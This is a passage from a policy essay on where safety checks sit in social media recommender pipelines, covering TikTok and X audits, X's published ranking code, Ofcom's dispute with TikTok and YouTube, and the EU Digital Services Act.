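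A clean recording is also hard to interpret. If 1% of the videos in a feed are harmful, a test account that watches 200 will see no harmful ones about 13% of the time. The median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, according to research cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), so 200 videos is a little over two days' viewing. A feed can also stay clean while the pool of videos it draws from gets steadily worse.

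Auditors can rule out some explanations by comparing accounts. The same paper cites an experiment on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds met harmful content sooner and more often than accounts of older users. If the platforms had ignored age, accounts that behaved alike should have seen about the same amount, so a missing age rule can't be the whole explanation. Something in the pipeline probably responds to the stated age, but auditors can't tell from the recordings whether candidate generation found more harmful videos for the younger accounts or ranking placed those videos higher.

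The results also apply only to the interface the researchers tested. Earlier audits of TikTok mainly used its website, so *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) developed a method for its mobile app.

### What an experiment on X can and can't blame

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports one of the strongest outside tests of a feed. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks, and they found a conservative shift in users' opinions. Because the assignment was random, existing differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the shift.

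The experiment can measure the effect of the algorithmic feed as a whole, but not of any single stage. Leibniz-HBI explains that X's alternative feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows. Switching between the two therefore changes the candidate pool as well as the order, and may change which safety filters apply.

A third group could help separate these causes. Its members would see only posts from accounts they follow, but in the algorithm's order. If their opinions shifted as much as those of people with the full algorithmic feed, the order would be the likely cause. If their opinions hardly shifted, the more likely cause would be posts from accounts they don't follow. X could easily run this test. Outsiders with a browser extension can reorder the posts X sends, but they can't retrieve the candidates X left out.

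### How far X's published code fills the gap

X's code releases give outsiders a rare but partial view of the stages that produce the final list. Elon Musk presented the January 2026 release as a victory for transparency. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said it didn't allow real auditing. X had left out the ranking weights "for security reasons", although it had published some in 2023. Ruggero Lazzaroni pointed out that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the trained model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased even if engineers write the rest carefully.

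X has since closed some of these gaps. In May it replaced two scripts with one that runs retrieval and ranking together, according to the engineering newsletter Machine Learning At Scale. The August release added the weights and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report on Slashdot. X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, said people could run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company.

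They can't run the same ranker that X uses, however. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), a blogger's reading of the August code, reports that X supplied a small demonstration model and uses a larger one itself. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the same release, lists other omissions. Together they give this picture:

| Part of the pipeline | Published by August 2026 | Still missing |
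|---|---|---|
| Candidate generation | How many posts each source may contribute | The live retrieval server and its indexes |
| Ranking | The weights and a small demonstration model | The trained model that X uses |
| Safety checks | The order of the filters and the families of rules | Some cut-offs, some rule files and the instructions given to language models that label posts |

Candidate generation is still the hardest stage to check. Without the live indexes, nobody outside X can reconstruct the pool of candidate posts behind a particular feed. An auditor who finds a violent post in that feed can read which checks should have stopped it, but can't tell whether a check failed or the pool held nothing better.

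Bekavac and Mayer examined X's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code, by starting from the finished timeline and tracing each decision back towards its source. They found 13 dead ends, where working code depended on something X hadn't published. For example, about 35 sources could supply posts from strangers, but settings outside the release determined which sources ran and how many posts each contributed.

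Four of the safety filters could remove posts that X's language model, Grok, had labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. All four were off in the published settings, and outsiders also couldn't see whether X had turned them on. The code didn't define "spam" either. An auditor who had Grok's instructions and ran the model again might still get a different label, so auditors would also need the stored labels.

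The January 2026 code was a rewrite, so those 13 gaps don't correspond one by one to gaps in it, but its withheld instructions and missing production models are gaps of the same kind. The 2025 release still contained code from 2023 that no longer ran, with 36 references to settings that X had since deleted. An auditor who overlooked this could blame X for rules it had dropped. Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

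X's tool for showing users the labels on their own posts adds a little evidence. X was testing it in August with a random group of eligible accounts at least a year old, according to Social Media Today. Users can't learn from it why someone else's harmful post reached them.

### Ofcom's dispute with TikTok and YouTube

Regulators can demand information that companies don't publish. In March 2026 Ofcom asked Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snap, TikTok and YouTube to strengthen their protections for children. On 21 May, Ofcom (2026) said that TikTok and YouTube had "failed to set out how they will make their recommender feeds safe for children". Both companies said their feeds were already safe. Meta promised to extend Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook, though Ofcom said it was too early to tell whether this would reduce harm.

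Ofcom based its criticism largely on research with children. In a four-week period, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds encountered harmful content, little changed since the children's safety duties took effect in July 2025. Of those children, 35% recalled seeing it while scrolling through a feed, or about a quarter of the age group. Among secondary-school children who saw harmful content, 53% recalled seeing some on TikTok and 36% on YouTube.

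These figures are good evidence that harmful material still reaches many children. They are less useful for comparing services, because children spend more time on some than on others. They also depend on what children remember and regard as harmful, and they can't show which stage let an item through.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each side counts, because a feed can have a low share of harmful views and still affect a high share of children. Suppose only 0.1% of the videos in a feed are harmful, which a company might well call safe. A child who watches 90 videos a day sees 2,520 in four weeks. If the harmful ones are spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one is about 92% (1 − 0.999²⁵²⁰).

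Ofcom had already sent Meta, TikTok and YouTube legally binding requests for information about how they detect harmful content and keep it from children. In May it said it was also exploring new inspection powers, which could let it require an audit by an independent expert or remotely observe detection, moderation, algorithms and age checks as they run. The law firm Slaughter and May described this as "intrusive", but an inspector could compare the candidate pool with the final list for the same test account, which a survey can't do.

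Ofcom promised a further update in July. In November it adopted the hold on suspected illegal content in children's feeds, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because much of the material harmful to children is legal. For example, a video promoting an eating disorder may not break any criminal law.

### What European law allows outsiders to ask for

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has stricter rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, summarises them. Four of the duties bear directly on the placement of checks:

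- The company must assess systemic risks, including those from the design of its algorithms. For a recommender, this should include candidate generation as well as the finished feed.
- It must reduce the risks it finds, which can mean changing the recommender.
- It must undergo independent audits.
- It must give vetted researchers access to data that they need to study these risks.

The European Commission can also require a company to explain its algorithms, and can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

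None of these duties mentions a specific stage, so an audit could examine only the finished feed and still look thorough, especially without an agreed method. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that such audits could become "audit-washing". They suggest using each dead end in X's code to write a precise data request. To study the early stages, researchers could ask for a random sample of candidate pools, with each item's harm label, its score and the reason for any removal.

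Access has been difficult to get in practice. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, which concerned researchers' access to data, X's advertising archive and the paid blue checkmark. The Commission didn't rule on how X selects or ranks posts, but a company that restricts researchers' access also makes those stages harder to investigate.

The Commission's preliminary finding on TikTok's recommendation of videos by 16- and 17-year-olds comes closer to addressing where a safety check is placed. The Commission could identify that problem from TikTok's eligibility rules. It would need data from inside the pipeline to tell whether a dieting video reached a child because the candidate pool contained unsuitable videos or because a penalty failed.

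Individual users have narrower rights. Onyx Digital Intelligence explains that the DSA treats demotion as a restriction, so a platform has to give the author a statement of reasons. Platforms must also describe the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. In the blogger's reading, X can lawfully withhold model weights, source code and instructions to a language model because these provisions don't require a company to publish them.

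The stricter rules now cover an AI answer service. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). Among other duties, OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

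Outsiders can see slightly more of the early stages when an answer service links to its sources. If an answer makes a false claim that also appears on a linked page, retrieval or the document check let it through. If the page is accurate, the model probably introduced the error. But the links don't show which pages the search found and dropped, or whether it missed a warning.

### What platforms could disclose about each stage

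Platforms could publish the share of harmful items in the candidate pool, after ranking, and in the final list, broken down by surface and age group. These figures would show how much a clean feed depends on its later checks.

Companies reasonably worry that disclosure helps people evade their checks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* raised this risk after the 2023 release. For example, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence, X's check for coordinated spam replies in the August 2026 code ignores threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, so a spammer who reads the code knows where to post. But the same code exempts accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to government bodies and officials, and the public has good reason to know about that exemption.

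Publishing detailed data can help spammers and expose users. A spammer can adjust posts to stay just below a published threshold, and one person's candidate pool may reveal that the system has linked them with eating disorders. Averages carry less risk, because a spammer can do little with the news that 3% of a pool was harmful last quarter, and an average over a million users reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Platforms should therefore publish the averages and give individual pools only to vetted researchers, under strict controls and with names removed.

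The trade-secret argument is stronger for trained models and detailed settings than for these averages. Even so, competitors could learn how a system works from a breakdown by candidate source. A regulator can receive that breakdown in confidence and judge whether the company has good reason to keep it from the public. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't make that judgment.

Judging platforms by their pool figures could also encourage them to block too much. A platform that bars every doubtful post at upload will have a cleaner pool than one that relies on accurate later checks, but it may block far more lawful posts. Companies would therefore also have to report how many harmless items they bar. They would need to use the same definition of harm too, because a company with a narrow definition could otherwise appear safer than it is. A service that generates recommendations with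 a single model has no candidate pool to report on, so its auditors would have to test the model with its constraints switched off.

Regulators could avoid these problems by setting rules only for outcomes, such as how often users see harmful material, and leaving the design to companies. Harm comes from the material that reaches people, and a rule about outcomes stays useful when engineers merge or replace stages. Ofcom's measures on feeds already let platforms choose the stage.

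Outcomes are a better basis for legal limits than stage figures, as long as they count lawful posts wrongly kept out of the pool as well as views of harmful posts. But rare outcomes are slow to measure, and regulators should also receive stage figures routinely. If they ask for these figures only after a platform exceeds a limit, they will not learn that its feed depended on a single check until that check has failed.
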